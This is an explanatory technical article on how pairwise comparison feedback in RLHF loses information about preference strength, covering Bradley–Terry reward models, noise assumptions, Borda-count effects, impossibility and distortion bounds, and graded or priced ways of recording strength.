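# Lost Preference Strength in Pairwise Comparison Feedback for RLHF

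## What a pairwise comparison records and what the reward model infers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system, most often a large language model, on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it when they cannot specify a good answer with a formula but people can recognise one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps. Developers first sample answers from the language model and collect human raters' feedback on them. They then fit a reward model, usually a neural network, which gives each answer a score meant to approximate the raters' evaluations. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score higher, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original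 model.

The feedback is most often a pairwise comparison, in which a rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. In some interfaces, the rater also records how much better it is. But Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training the reward model.

A pairwise comparison records only ordinal information, meaning the order in which a rater ranks the answers. Cardinal information also includes relative preference strength, or how much better the rater finds one answer than another, compared with other pairs. Suppose one rater values three answers at 1, 2 and 3, and another values them at 1, 2 and 100. Both rank the answers in the same order. Only cardinal information would show that the second rater's preference for the third answer over the second is 98 times as strong as their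 preference for the second over the first.

Casper and colleagues write that comparisons lack "precise information on the intensity of preferences". They attribute the problem to a tradeoff between rich and efficient feedback, which they class as "fundamental", meaning that only a method other than RLHF could fully overcome it. Their reason, given in one line of an appendix, is that richer annotation requires more effort. This does not imply that preference strength cannot be recorded, and the same passage discusses numerical ratings and sliders as feedback for RLHF, along with their faults. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make a stronger claim, an impossibility theorem about what any algorithm can achieve from the order of preferences alone.

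### From win rates to reward gaps

A reward model outputs numbers, so developers need a rule that connects choices to sizes. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, given prompt x, depend only on the reward gap, the difference between the two scores:

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

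Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Training minimises the average, over all comparisons in the dataset, of

loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is large when the rejected answer scores higher, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen answer's score rises further above the rejected answer's. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the loss.

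Bradley–Terry is the two-option case of the Boltzmann model of choice, in which a person picks each option with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its utility. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) derive this formula from a rater who perceives each option's utility with some random error and picks the option that looks best. The formula results if the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve.

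On this account raters slip more often when two answers are close in value, and that is how strength can enter a dataset of bare choices. Turning the formula round gives the gap from the win rate p:

gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

An answer that wins 60% of the time has an inferred reward lead of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. One that wins 88% has a lead of about 2, so the inferred preference is roughly five times as strong. At 99%, the lead is 4.6.

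The estimate of the gap gets less precise as preferences get stronger. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the statistical information that one label carries about the gap, which in the standard model is p(1 − p), where p is the win rate. This is highest at an even split and about 25 times lower at a 99% win rate. With a hundred labels for one pair, the standard error of the gap is about 0.2 near an even split and about 1 at 99%.

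### What the inference takes for granted

Even with plenty of labels, inferring the utility gap between two answers from a win rate requires assumptions about the noise. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state them in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*: every answer has a fixed utility, each annotator judges it with some bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution. If that difference follows a Gaussian distribution instead, the same choices imply different gaps. The choice of distribution makes little difference for moderate preferences. The gap at an 88% win rate is 4.9 times the gap at 60% under the logistic distribution and 4.6 times under the Gaussian. At 99.9%, it is 17 times the gap at 60% under the logistic and 12 times under the Gaussian.

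Small changes to the assumed noise can have an even larger effect on the inferred reward gap. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues describes an early RLHF system whose designers assumed that raters choose at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, no answer can be expected to win more than 95% of its comparisons. A 95% win rate would therefore imply an infinite reward gap, compared with a gap of 2.9 under plain Bradley–Terry.

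Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence against the logistic curve, though it is weaker than it looks. They asked labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs, and the amounts were more peaked and had thinner tails than a logistic distribution. But those amounts reflect both the noise around each gap and how gaps vary from pair to pair, and Bradley–Terry restricts only the noise.

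The noise must also have the same scale on every prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, relax this by dividing the gap by a noise scale q(x) that depends on the prompt:

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ((r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / q(x))

Pairwise choices identify only the ratio of the true score gap between two answers to the noise in raters' judgments. If the true gap is 2, the better answer wins 88% of the time on a clear prompt with a noise scale of 1. On a vague prompt where raters are five times as noisy, it wins 60% of the time, and a standard reward model fitted to those frequencies would estimate the gap as 0.41. A noise scale shared by all prompts would be harmless because it would stretch or shrink every score equally. A noise scale that varies between prompts distorts comparisons between them, and collecting more labels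 of the same kind does not correct this.

Then there is the assumption of one underlying scorer. A 60% win rate can come from raters who all lean slightly towards A. It can also come from a group in which six in ten strongly prefer A and four in ten strongly prefer B. Bradley–Terry assigns a gap of 0.41 either way. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% in well-known RLHF projects, among annotators and between annotators and researchers, and they object that current techniques treat such differences as noise. Some of what the reward model registers as weak preference is probably disagreement. (Preferences that run in a cycle fit a single score even less well.)

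Because the reward model infers preference strength from noise in the choices, perfectly consistent raters reveal less about it than error-prone ones. If the two raters with values of 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 100 never make errors, both choose the third answer over the second every time, and their data are identical. If both err as the Boltzmann model predicts, the first rater chooses the third answer over the second about 73% of the time, while the second rater does so practically always, so the difference in strength becomes visible.

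*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proved a general version for comparisons between sequences of actions. Boltzmann-noisy comparisons determine the reward of every possible step. Noiseless comparisons reveal only the order, and in some environments they fit every reward function that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result needs unlimited data, with many labels for each pair, and noise of exactly the right structure. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls dependence on such noise "an undesirable crutch". The objection is fair, because a developer who writes clearer guidelines and gets more consistent labels improves the data by any ordinary standard but also removes part of its only signal of preference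 strength.

Whitfill and Slocum give an example with two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Raters would choose the better answer nearly every time in both pairs. If the better answer wins 99% of the comparisons in each pair, the reward model infers a reward gap of 4.6 for both, and a million more labels would only make that estimate more precise.

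The assumption of a common noise scale arguably fails here. The two answers in the typo pair are otherwise identical, so raters easily notice the typo, and a trivial difference settles every choice. A win rate measures how reliably raters can tell which answer is better, which tracks importance only if telling is equally hard for every pair. The two fixes could even be ranked backwards. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which human evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, and if raters overlook the medical error, its correction would get the smaller gap. Whitfill and Slocum report no measured win rates for these two pairs, but their argument depends only on the premise that near-unanimous choices can differ greatly in importance, which is hard to deny.

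### One label per pair

Real datasets seldom contain win rates for individual pairs. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that applies Bradley–Terry to whole language models. Its data covered 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In a typical RLHF dataset, each answer is compared with only one other answer, once. N answers therefore get N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N.

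A single label amounts to a win rate of 100%, for which the formula gives an infinite gap. The training loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.69 at a gap of 0 to 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5, but it never reaches zero. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that unrestrained training on such labels could in principle push the gaps towards infinity.

In practice the network cannot treat every pair separately, because it computes scores from features that many answers share. Suppose a thousand pairs each set an answer with a worked example against one without, and the answer with the example wins 600 times. If nothing else distinguishes the pairs, the network fits the data best by scoring that answer 0.41 higher. It then infers preference strength from the win rate across similar pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated choices from known utilities, trained ordinary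 Bradley–Terry models on them, and found a correlation clearly above zero between true and predicted gap sizes. They caution that strength learned this way can be weak and noisy, and that it depends on the model's assumptions and architecture. Sun and colleagues show theoretically that if Bradley–Terry holds and the true reward is a smooth function of the answer's features, a suitable neural network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate.

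Pooling cannot fix the model's assumptions, though. Raters agree almost unanimously on pairs that differ by a typo and on pairs that differ by a glaring medical error, so thousands of each would produce two large gaps and no evidence about which should be larger. Pooling also cannot put subjects that raters never compare on a common scale. Kaufmann and colleagues note that if a dataset compares poems only with poems and code only with code, it gives no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. For a similar reason, pooling cannot be used to measure how noise varies. Khorasani and colleagues have only one distinct pair of answers for most prompts in their training data, so they use a single shared network to estimate noise from features of the prompt. They do not claim that the estimate equals the raters' true noise.

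Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, analyze comparison data without assuming that true scores exist. They argue that a comparison dataset encodes the probability, for each prompt and pair of answers, that one answer is the winner. Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these probabilities if and only if the odds of A beating B equal a positive number for A divided by a positive number for B. One way to guarantee this is to draw the winning and losing answers independently for each prompt. An answer's score is then, up to a constant, the logarithm of its frequency among the winners divided by its frequency among the losers. That ratio depends on how developers built the dataset as well as on what raters think. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may not fit when developers produce the chosen answer by editing the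 rejected one, which is how someone would construct the spelling pair.

When the preference probabilities do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, training still converges, but to the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. Two developers with the same raters but a different mix of pairs can therefore end up with different reward gaps. Pukdee and colleagues checked the convergence on synthetic data, using one set of probabilities that fitted the model and one that did not. Both sets had the same closest approximation, and after 131,072 comparisons the learned scores were close to it in both cases. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities was 2.8 percentage points where the model fitted and 6.6 where it did not.

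With limited data, how well training recovers the order of answers depends on the margin, which is the size of the true gaps in score, and connectivity, which is roughly how well the compared pairs cover the differences that matter in use. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general instruction-following comparisons. Accuracy, which counts only whether the better answer scores higher, was lowest (74%) for a safety-focused dataset with low connectivity to the test and highest (82%) for one drawn from the same source as the test. Learning the order of answers and learning the strength of preferences can be very different goals. In a synthetic experiment, reward models learned the order from fewer comparisons when the researchers replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ranks, which keep the order but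 discard the original distances.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, because any transformation of its scores that preserves their order leaves the same answer on top. This holds when a developer generates several answers to one prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. But reinforcement learning changes a single set of weights that serves every prompt, so an update that improves answers to one prompt can worsen answers to another.

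## When missing strength leads training to the wrong answer

In an example from Casper and colleagues, a developer must steer a language model towards one of two kinds of answer, A or B, across many prompts. The evaluator always values A at 1, but values B at 10 on 40% of prompts and at 0 on the other 60%, where they overlook its merits. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the feedback favours A, although B's average value is 4 and A's is 1. Casper and colleagues describe the general effect as favouring a high median over a high average.

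If the 10 were a 2, the evaluator would still prefer B on the same 40% of prompts, so every label would stay the same, but B's average would drop to 0.8 and A would become the better choice. A method that uses only these labels will pick the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

More options can help. Add an answer C that the evaluator always values at 5. B beats C on 40% of prompts if its high value is 10, and never if it is 2. The difference shows up in the Borda count, which is an option's average probability of winning against the other options:

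| Option | Average value if B is worth 10 or 0 | Borda count | Average value if B is worth 2 or 0 | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| B | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 5 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.0 |

The Borda count now puts A and B in the right order in both cases. Comparisons with C give some information about preference strength, since anyone who prefers B to C must value B above 5. But this only helps if C's value is in a useful range. If C were worth 1.5, B would beat it on 40% of prompts in both cases, and the Borda count would always put B above A, which is wrong when B's high value is 2.

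The Borda count also depends on how many versions of each answer are in the pool. In the earlier example where C is worth 5 and B is worth 10 or 0, adding three near-copies of A that raters cannot tell apart from it raises A's Borda count from 0.30 to 0.42. B's count stays at 0.40, so A overtakes B even though no rater's preferences have changed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that near-copies are common in language-model data because sampled answers tend to repeat a few ideas in different words.

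### Why reward models follow the Borda count

Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for data with hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not given to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity and whatever determines whether the evaluator notices B's merits. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs and a reward model that can give every answer its own score.

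Training raises an answer's score when the model predicts too few wins for it and lowers the score when the model predicts too many. At the minimum of the loss, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. A higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity used in this proof, that the predicted and actual rates are equal, to Zermelo, before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

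The theorem guarantees only the order of the answers. In the example where B is worth 10 or 0 and C is worth 5, the fitted scores put B 0.31 above A and C 1.24 above B, while the true averages differ by 3 and 1, respectively. The reward model ranks all three answers correctly but reverses which gap is larger.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, for each hidden context, the Borda count in effect replaces an answer's utility with its percentile among all the answers, then averages the percentiles across contexts. A strong preference counts for more than a weak one only if other answers lie between the two being compared. If utilities are roughly bell-shaped, very good and very bad answers get less weight than they would in an average of utilities.

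The paper's main example is a hypothetical chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather see something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, and low-income students lose advice they need to afford college. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 50. Mentioning it is then worth 9.2 units per student on average but wins only 20% of comparisons.

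Calling this result wrong assumes that average utility is the right goal. That seems fair for the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, which some developers may want. Those developers should choose the Borda count deliberately, but a standard reward model applies it by default.

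Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches the order of average utility if hidden context shifts each answer's utility by an independent random amount from the same distribution, under a mild condition on the distribution's shape. Casper and colleagues' example doesn't meet this assumption because only B's value varies. The grant example doesn't meet it either, since the grant's value depends heavily on income.

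One might hope that the ranking is safe at least when the majority is right about every pair. It isn't. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a counterexample with three options:

- Option a is worth 10 to 60% of raters and 0 to the rest, for an average of 6.
- Option b is worth 3 to 90% of raters and 1 to the rest, for an average of 2.8.
- Option c is worth 2 to everyone.

The 60% who value a at 10 all prefer it to b and c, and 90% prefer b to c, so in each pair the majority prefers the option with the higher average value. But the Borda counts are 0.60 for a and 0.65 for b, because b beats c so often. With only a and b in the pool, the reward model would have ranked them correctly. So adding options to the pool can lose information about strength as well as recover it.

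*Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that the same reversal can happen when raters agree on values. Suppose they all agree that A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. If A beats B and C about 60% of the time each, and B beats C 88% of the time, the reward model ranks B first. This happens because raters easily see why B is better than C but tend to miss the larger advantage of A over C.

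Developers can also discard the little information about preference strength that the pool provides. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems reduce several raters' labels to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. In the example with C worth 5, the majority prefers C to A, C to B and A to B whether B's high value is 10 or 2, so the two cases again look the same. A real reward model also cannot score every answer separately and must compute scores from shared features. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that, under this constraint, training can reverse even a preference on which all raters agree.

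### Two sets of priorities, one dataset

These examples involve disagreement and oversight, but Whitfill and Slocum show that training can reach the wrong answer without either. They consider a single developer with consistent preferences, so there are no preferences to aggregate across people. Their impossibility proof goes as follows.

1. The developer has preferences over whole models as well as over individual answers. Any consistent set of priorities among prompts is possible.
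2. The dataset lists pairs of answers and records only which answer in each pair the developer prefers.
3. Training has to choose between two models that differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, say, and model 2 gives the better answer to a request for a poem.
4. Imagine two developers who agree on the better answer to both prompts. One cares more about medicine and prefers model 1, while the other cares more about poetry and prefers model 2.
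5. Their datasets are identical, so any algorithm gives both developers the same model, and one of them gets the model they like less.

So no algorithm can pick the most preferred model for every developer from ordinal data alone, however many comparisons it uses. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of a model that wins on two of three prompts, where the improvements are worth 0.2 each, but loses on the third, a medical prompt where the improvement is worth 100.

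Step 3 is the premise most open to empirical doubt. If some achievable model gave the best answer to every prompt, the order of answers would be enough to identify it, without knowing how much each prompt mattered. Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs in a run of direct preference optimization (DPO) by tracking the loss on 100 held-out comparisons. DPO trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts had a higher loss at the end of the run than at the start.

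That is decent evidence that training helps some prompts and hurts others. It does not show that the prompts that got worse mattered more than those that improved, or that no model could have done better on all 100. Some of the prompts that got worse may also have pairs with labels most raters would dispute, and good training should raise the loss on those pairs.

### How much do noisy labels rescue?

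The theorem covers only cases where the label always matches the preferred answer. Real labels are noisy, and noise can reveal preference strength. If both developers choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, repeated labels will show which of them cares more about medicine, and step 5 fails.

But this solution depends on the Bradley–Terry assumptions about noise, and Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, doubt that developers can rely on them in practice. They also show that some natural kinds of noise don't reveal preference strength. Suppose an answer with utility u beats an answer with utility v with probability u / (u + v). Answers with utilities 2 and 1 on one prompt then give the same 67% win rate as answers with utilities 0.02 and 0.01 on another. A Bradley–Terry model fits these choices perfectly, with scores equal to the logarithms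 of the utilities, but the data don't show which prompt has more at stake.

The theorem also requires an algorithm to succeed for every possible set of priorities, which is a strong requirement. A developer who already knows that medical errors matter more than clumsy verse can give medical prompts extra weight, and the proof doesn't rule out an algorithm that works well for that developer. But the information about strength would then come from the developer rather than the labels, which is more or less what Whitfill and Slocum are arguing for.

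The theorem rules out methods that rely only on the preference order, but not methods that add outside knowledge about the noise or the prompts.

The proof also does not establish how large the loss is, and it could be trivial if the two models are nearly equal. Zhao and colleagues do quantify the loss, treating a pretrained model as a fixed stock of strategies and further training as learning which strategy to use for each query. They prove that for any such model and any training algorithm, there is some goal on which the result falls short of the best achievable by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with perfect, unlimited labels, provided that queries far outnumber strategies. However, the result describes only the least favourable goal, and nobody knows how many strategies a real model has.

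In their simplest example, a model must use one strategy for three queries. As one instance of their general pattern, suppose strategy A is worth 1, 1 and 0 on the three queries, strategy B is worth 0, 0 and 1, and strategy C is worth 0.9 on each. C has the highest total, 2.7 against 2 for A, but it is not the best on any query, and the Borda count selects A.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that backtracking, where a model stops to recheck and revise its reasoning, is a strategy of this kind. It is a slight disadvantage on easy problems but leads to the correct answer on some hard ones. They generated two correct answers to each of 50 questions, one with backtracking and one without, and used the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of a human rater. Gemini preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. This result is at most suggestive, because the rater was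 not human and comparing two correct answers leaves out the problems where backtracking helps.

### The worst case for noisy and varied users

Noise helps less when labels come from many people. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit from an answer, 20% lose 100, and all choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The answer wins 58% of comparisons, so a single reward model scores it above the alternative, even though users lose 19.2 units on average. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) gives a general two-group construction in which standard RLHF gets the social preference wrong and the harm can grow without limit.

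Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how bad the outcome can get when every utility lies between 0 and 1. In their model, a user prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where u is that user's utility and β sets how strongly choices depend on differences in utility. At β = 1, a user picks an option with utility 1 over one with utility 0 about 73% of the time. At β = 5, the user picks it 99.3% of the time.

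They measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method achieves. A distortion of 1 means no loss. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with an unlimited number of users. This comes to about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10.

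The proof uses a small minority that cares intensely. Take β = 5 and a large number of options, one of which is special. About 2.5% of users value the special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 97.5% value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.01. With these proportions the two groups' preferences cancel out, and every option beats every other exactly half the time. The labels therefore don't show which option is special, so a method can only guess, and with many options it will almost always pick the wrong one. The special option has an average utility of about 0.025, which is about 2.5 times the others' average of just under 0.01.

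The groups can cancel out because the logistic curve flattens. A utility gap of 0.01 moves a user's choice probability 1.25 percentage points away from an even split. A gap of 1 is 100 times as large but moves it 49.3 points, only 39.5 times as far, so the smaller gap has about 2.5 times as much effect per unit of utility. If choice probability rose in a straight line with utility, average win rates would reveal average utilities and the problem would disappear. The curve is almost straight over the relevant range when β is low, which is why a better guarantee is possible with very noisy users than with reliable ones.

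The figure of 2.5 is a worst case, not a measured loss. It comes from a population constructed so that every comparison splits evenly, and real groups of users will seldom do that. Applying the bound to a deployed system would also require a value of β for its users. The result does establish that no algorithm can guarantee better performance on this kind of data, though particular methods can do worse, and standard RLHF does. An average can also hide a badly served group, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether one method can meet the same bound for several overlapping groups at once.

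The limit of one comparison per user matters a great deal because, with many repeated comparisons from one person, Bradley–Terry would recover that person's utilities, so a method could choose the best option for them. Even two comparisons per user can expose the minority in the construction, because someone who picks the special option once is likely to pick it again. Gölz and colleagues show that standard RLHF would not benefit, since it ignores which labels came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out the whole mix of preferences in a population. Asking about strength directly may also require few ratings. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps distortion below a fixed constant, however many options there are, using a number of numerical ratings that grows only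 as the square of the logarithm of the option count.

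## Ways to record preference strength, and how well they work

Developers can ask raters how strong a preference is, or infer it from data they already record, such as how long the rater took to choose. They can ask with a graded comparison, where the rater marks an answer as, say, "slightly better" or "significantly better", or with a slider, where the rater picks any point between the two answers. Raters can also name a price for the better answer or judge which of two preferences is stronger.

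A slider gives finer numbers than a few grades do, but the numbers aren't necessarily comparable between raters, because one may use the ends of the scale freely while another stays near the middle. Kaufmann and colleagues add that explicit strength labels take extra effort and depend on people's insight into their own judgements. These concerns also apply to grades, which developers use more often.

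### Grades and margins

Meta used graded comparisons for its Llama 2 language models in 2023. As Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe the method, Meta subtracted a margin m from the reward gap before computing the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

margin loss = −ln σ(gap − m)

Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". At a reward gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 with a margin of 0 and 1.31 with a margin of 3. Training therefore keeps widening the gap for strong preferences after it has nearly stopped widening it for weak ones. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the margin improved the accuracy of Llama 2's helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs that were easier to tell apart.

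*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta again collected four grades for Llama 3, but treated the top two as the same and discarded pairs with the lower two. Meta therefore used the grades only to select pairs. Dropping weak preferences probably removes many disputed labels, but it also removes the pairs from which the reward model could learn which differences are small.

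Two other formulas keep the grades. The scaled loss, which Nvidia's researchers proposed with their HelpSteer2 dataset, multiplies the ordinary loss by a weight w of 3, 2 or 1. The soft-label loss, which Apple's researchers have used, treats each grade as a probability p that the chosen answer is better:

scaled loss = −w · ln σ(gap)

soft-label loss = −p · ln σ(gap) − (1 − p) · ln σ(−gap)

The table gives the rate at which each loss falls as the gap widens, starting from a gap of 2. A negative number means training narrows the gap.

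| Grade | Margin loss (m = 3, 2, 1, 0) | Scaled loss (w = 3, 2, 1) | Soft-label loss (p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Better | 0.50 | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| Slightly better | 0.27 | 0.12 | −0.13 |
| Negligibly better | 0.12 | – | −0.23 |

Only the soft-label loss has a finite target gap for each grade, from 0.6 for the bottom grade to 2.9 for the top. The other two losses keep falling as the gap grows.

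The scaled loss has the same effect as counting a strong preference three times. Suppose an answer with a worked example wins 60 comparisons at the top grade and loses 40 at the bottom one. The weighted tally is 180 to 40, which raises the reward gap from 0.41 to 1.50. But the top weight caps how much a rater can express. In the college-advice example, if the 20% of students who need the Pell Grant mark "significantly better" and the other 80% mark "slightly better", the weighted tally per 100 students is 60 to 80 against mentioning the grant. With these weights, a minority smaller than a quarter can't win, no matter how strong its preference is.

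The developer also chooses the numbers in all three formulas. The labels give no basis for treating "significantly better" as three times as strong as "slightly better". Liu and colleagues propose setting the values in the instructions to raters, by defining "slightly better" to mean that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. They assume that the grades, once converted to percentages, are right on average. For instance, if 80% of people prefer an answer, raters with three options could choose "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time, which averages to 80% when "better" counts as 100% and "same" as 50%. Under that assumption, they prove that finer grades give a tighter bound on the reward model's error on new data. In their experiments, finer grades also made reward models more accurate.

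This gives the grades a clear meaning, but they measure how many people prefer an answer rather than how strongly they prefer it. Nearly everyone prefers the answer without the spelling error, so a rater who follows the instructions must give that pair the top grade, the same grade as the pair that contains dangerous medical advice.

### Learning the cut-offs between grades

Afsharrad and colleagues avoid choosing the numbers by hand. They use an ordered logit model, a standard statistical tool for ordered categories, in which a rater perceives the reward gap with some logistic noise and reports the grade whose interval contains the result. If c is the upper cut-off of a grade, then

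P(this grade or a lower one) = σ(c − gap)

With five grades, cut-offs at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and a reward gap of 2, the top grade has probability 1 − σ(0) = 0.50. The next grade has probability σ(0) − σ(−1.5) = 0.32, and "about the same" has 0.11. The two grades that favor the lower-reward answer have 0.06 and 0.02. Training adjusts the scores and the cut-offs together to make the observed grades as likely as possible, so the grades need not be evenly spaced. However, all raters share the same cut-offs, so the model cannot account for some raters giving the top grade more readily than others.

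On 448 held-out comparisons from HelpSteer2, which has seven grades including ties, the ordered logit model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also trained reward models with the three older formulas and fitted cut-offs to them afterwards. The best of these was exactly right 16.1% of the time and within one grade 48.7% of the time. A random guess among seven grades would be exactly right 14% of the time, so the older models had learned very little about the grades. The ordered logit model had learned more, but its exact accuracy on its own training data was 60.2%, about twice its accuracy on the held-out comparisons.

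The gains on general benchmarks are less clear. Afsharrad and colleagues tested three language models, two training datasets and two benchmarks, for twelve comparisons. Their main version, which places the cut-offs symmetrically around zero, had the highest overall score in seven, another of their versions in one, and the older formulas in four. Averaged over the six runs on each benchmark, the main version scored higher than the best older formula by about 2 percentage points on RewardBench and 1 on RM-Bench. Each result comes from a single training run.

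A test with corrupted labels suggests that these benchmarks depend little on exact grades. Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved every training label up or down one grade, and the RewardBench score went from 84.3% to 84.6%. They rightly present this as robustness, but RewardBench only checks whether the better answer scores higher. A one-grade shift never reverses a preference, so the benchmark could hardly have detected the loss of information about strength.

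When Afsharrad and colleagues' ordered logit model ranked a pair wrongly, its average reward gap in the wrong direction was 0.50, which is 87% smaller than the 3.83 for ordinary Bradley–Terry. However, the two models' raw gaps are probably not on comparable scales. Doubling every score leaves a model's rankings unchanged but doubles the size of its errors. Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the cut-offs small, and they show that it also limits the scores, which otherwise grow without limit. The ordinary model has no such penalty. A fair comparison would divide each model's errors by the typical size of its correct gaps. The number of errors does not depend on scale, and the ordered logit model made 35% fewer of them (282, compared with 433).

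### Confidence or importance?

A rater might mark "significantly better" because a lot is at stake or because the choice is obvious. Khorasani and colleagues examined what these grades predict in HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators grade each pair. They withheld one annotator's judgement and kept the cases in which all the others preferred the same answer. The withheld annotator agreed with the others 96.4% of the time when their grades were weak and 100% of the time when their grades were strong.

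So the grades carry information, but Khorasani and colleagues say the result does not show that they are equally spaced or calibrated. They also say it cannot distinguish a large difference in value from a difference that is large relative to the noise.

In principle, grades could distinguish a small gap on a clear prompt from a larger gap on a vague one. In the earlier example, a true gap of 0.4 on the clear prompt and 2 on the vague prompt both give a 60% win rate. With the cut-offs used above, raters would give the top grade 17% of the time on the clear prompt and 50% on the vague one, where they would also give the bottom grade 31% of the time. But this only works if raters keep their cut-offs fixed. If they use strong grades more cautiously when they feel unsure, the two prompts can look the same.

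Khorasani and colleagues try to account for noise in training, with a method they call uncertainty-normalized margins. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), and its main loss is

−ln σ((gap − τk) / q(x))

where k is the grade from 1 to 3, τ sets the size of the margins and q(x) is a learned scale for the prompt. A larger q makes the loss less sensitive to whether the gap reaches its margin. To estimate q, they divide the prompts into five groups and train five trial models, each on four of the groups. They then compare each trial model's gaps with the graded margins on the group it has not seen. The scale may also absorb the trial models' own errors, and the margins are still evenly spaced.

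The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter model's answers beat those of ordinary DPO on 800 prompts, as judged by a separate reward model. Length normalization means dividing an answer's score by its length.

| Training method | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Graded margins | 54.8% |
| Graded margins and learned scale | 55.8% |
| Graded margins and length normalization | 56.6% |
| Graded margins, learned scale and length normalization | 65.3% |
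| SimPO (length normalization, no grades) | 58.9% |

The full combination did best by a clear margin, but the grades alone added little. SimPO, an existing method that does not use the grades, beat every version except the full one. These figures all come from one training seed.

### Putting a price on the better answer

Whitfill and Slocum reject ordinary rating scales because an answer scored 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully a fifth as good as one scored 5. They want values that can be added, so that one improvement worth 5 justifies giving up four improvements worth 1 each. They propose willingness to pay, a standard measure in economics. Training minimises (gap − w)², where gap is the difference between the model's rewards for the two answers and w is the amount a labeler would pay for the better one.

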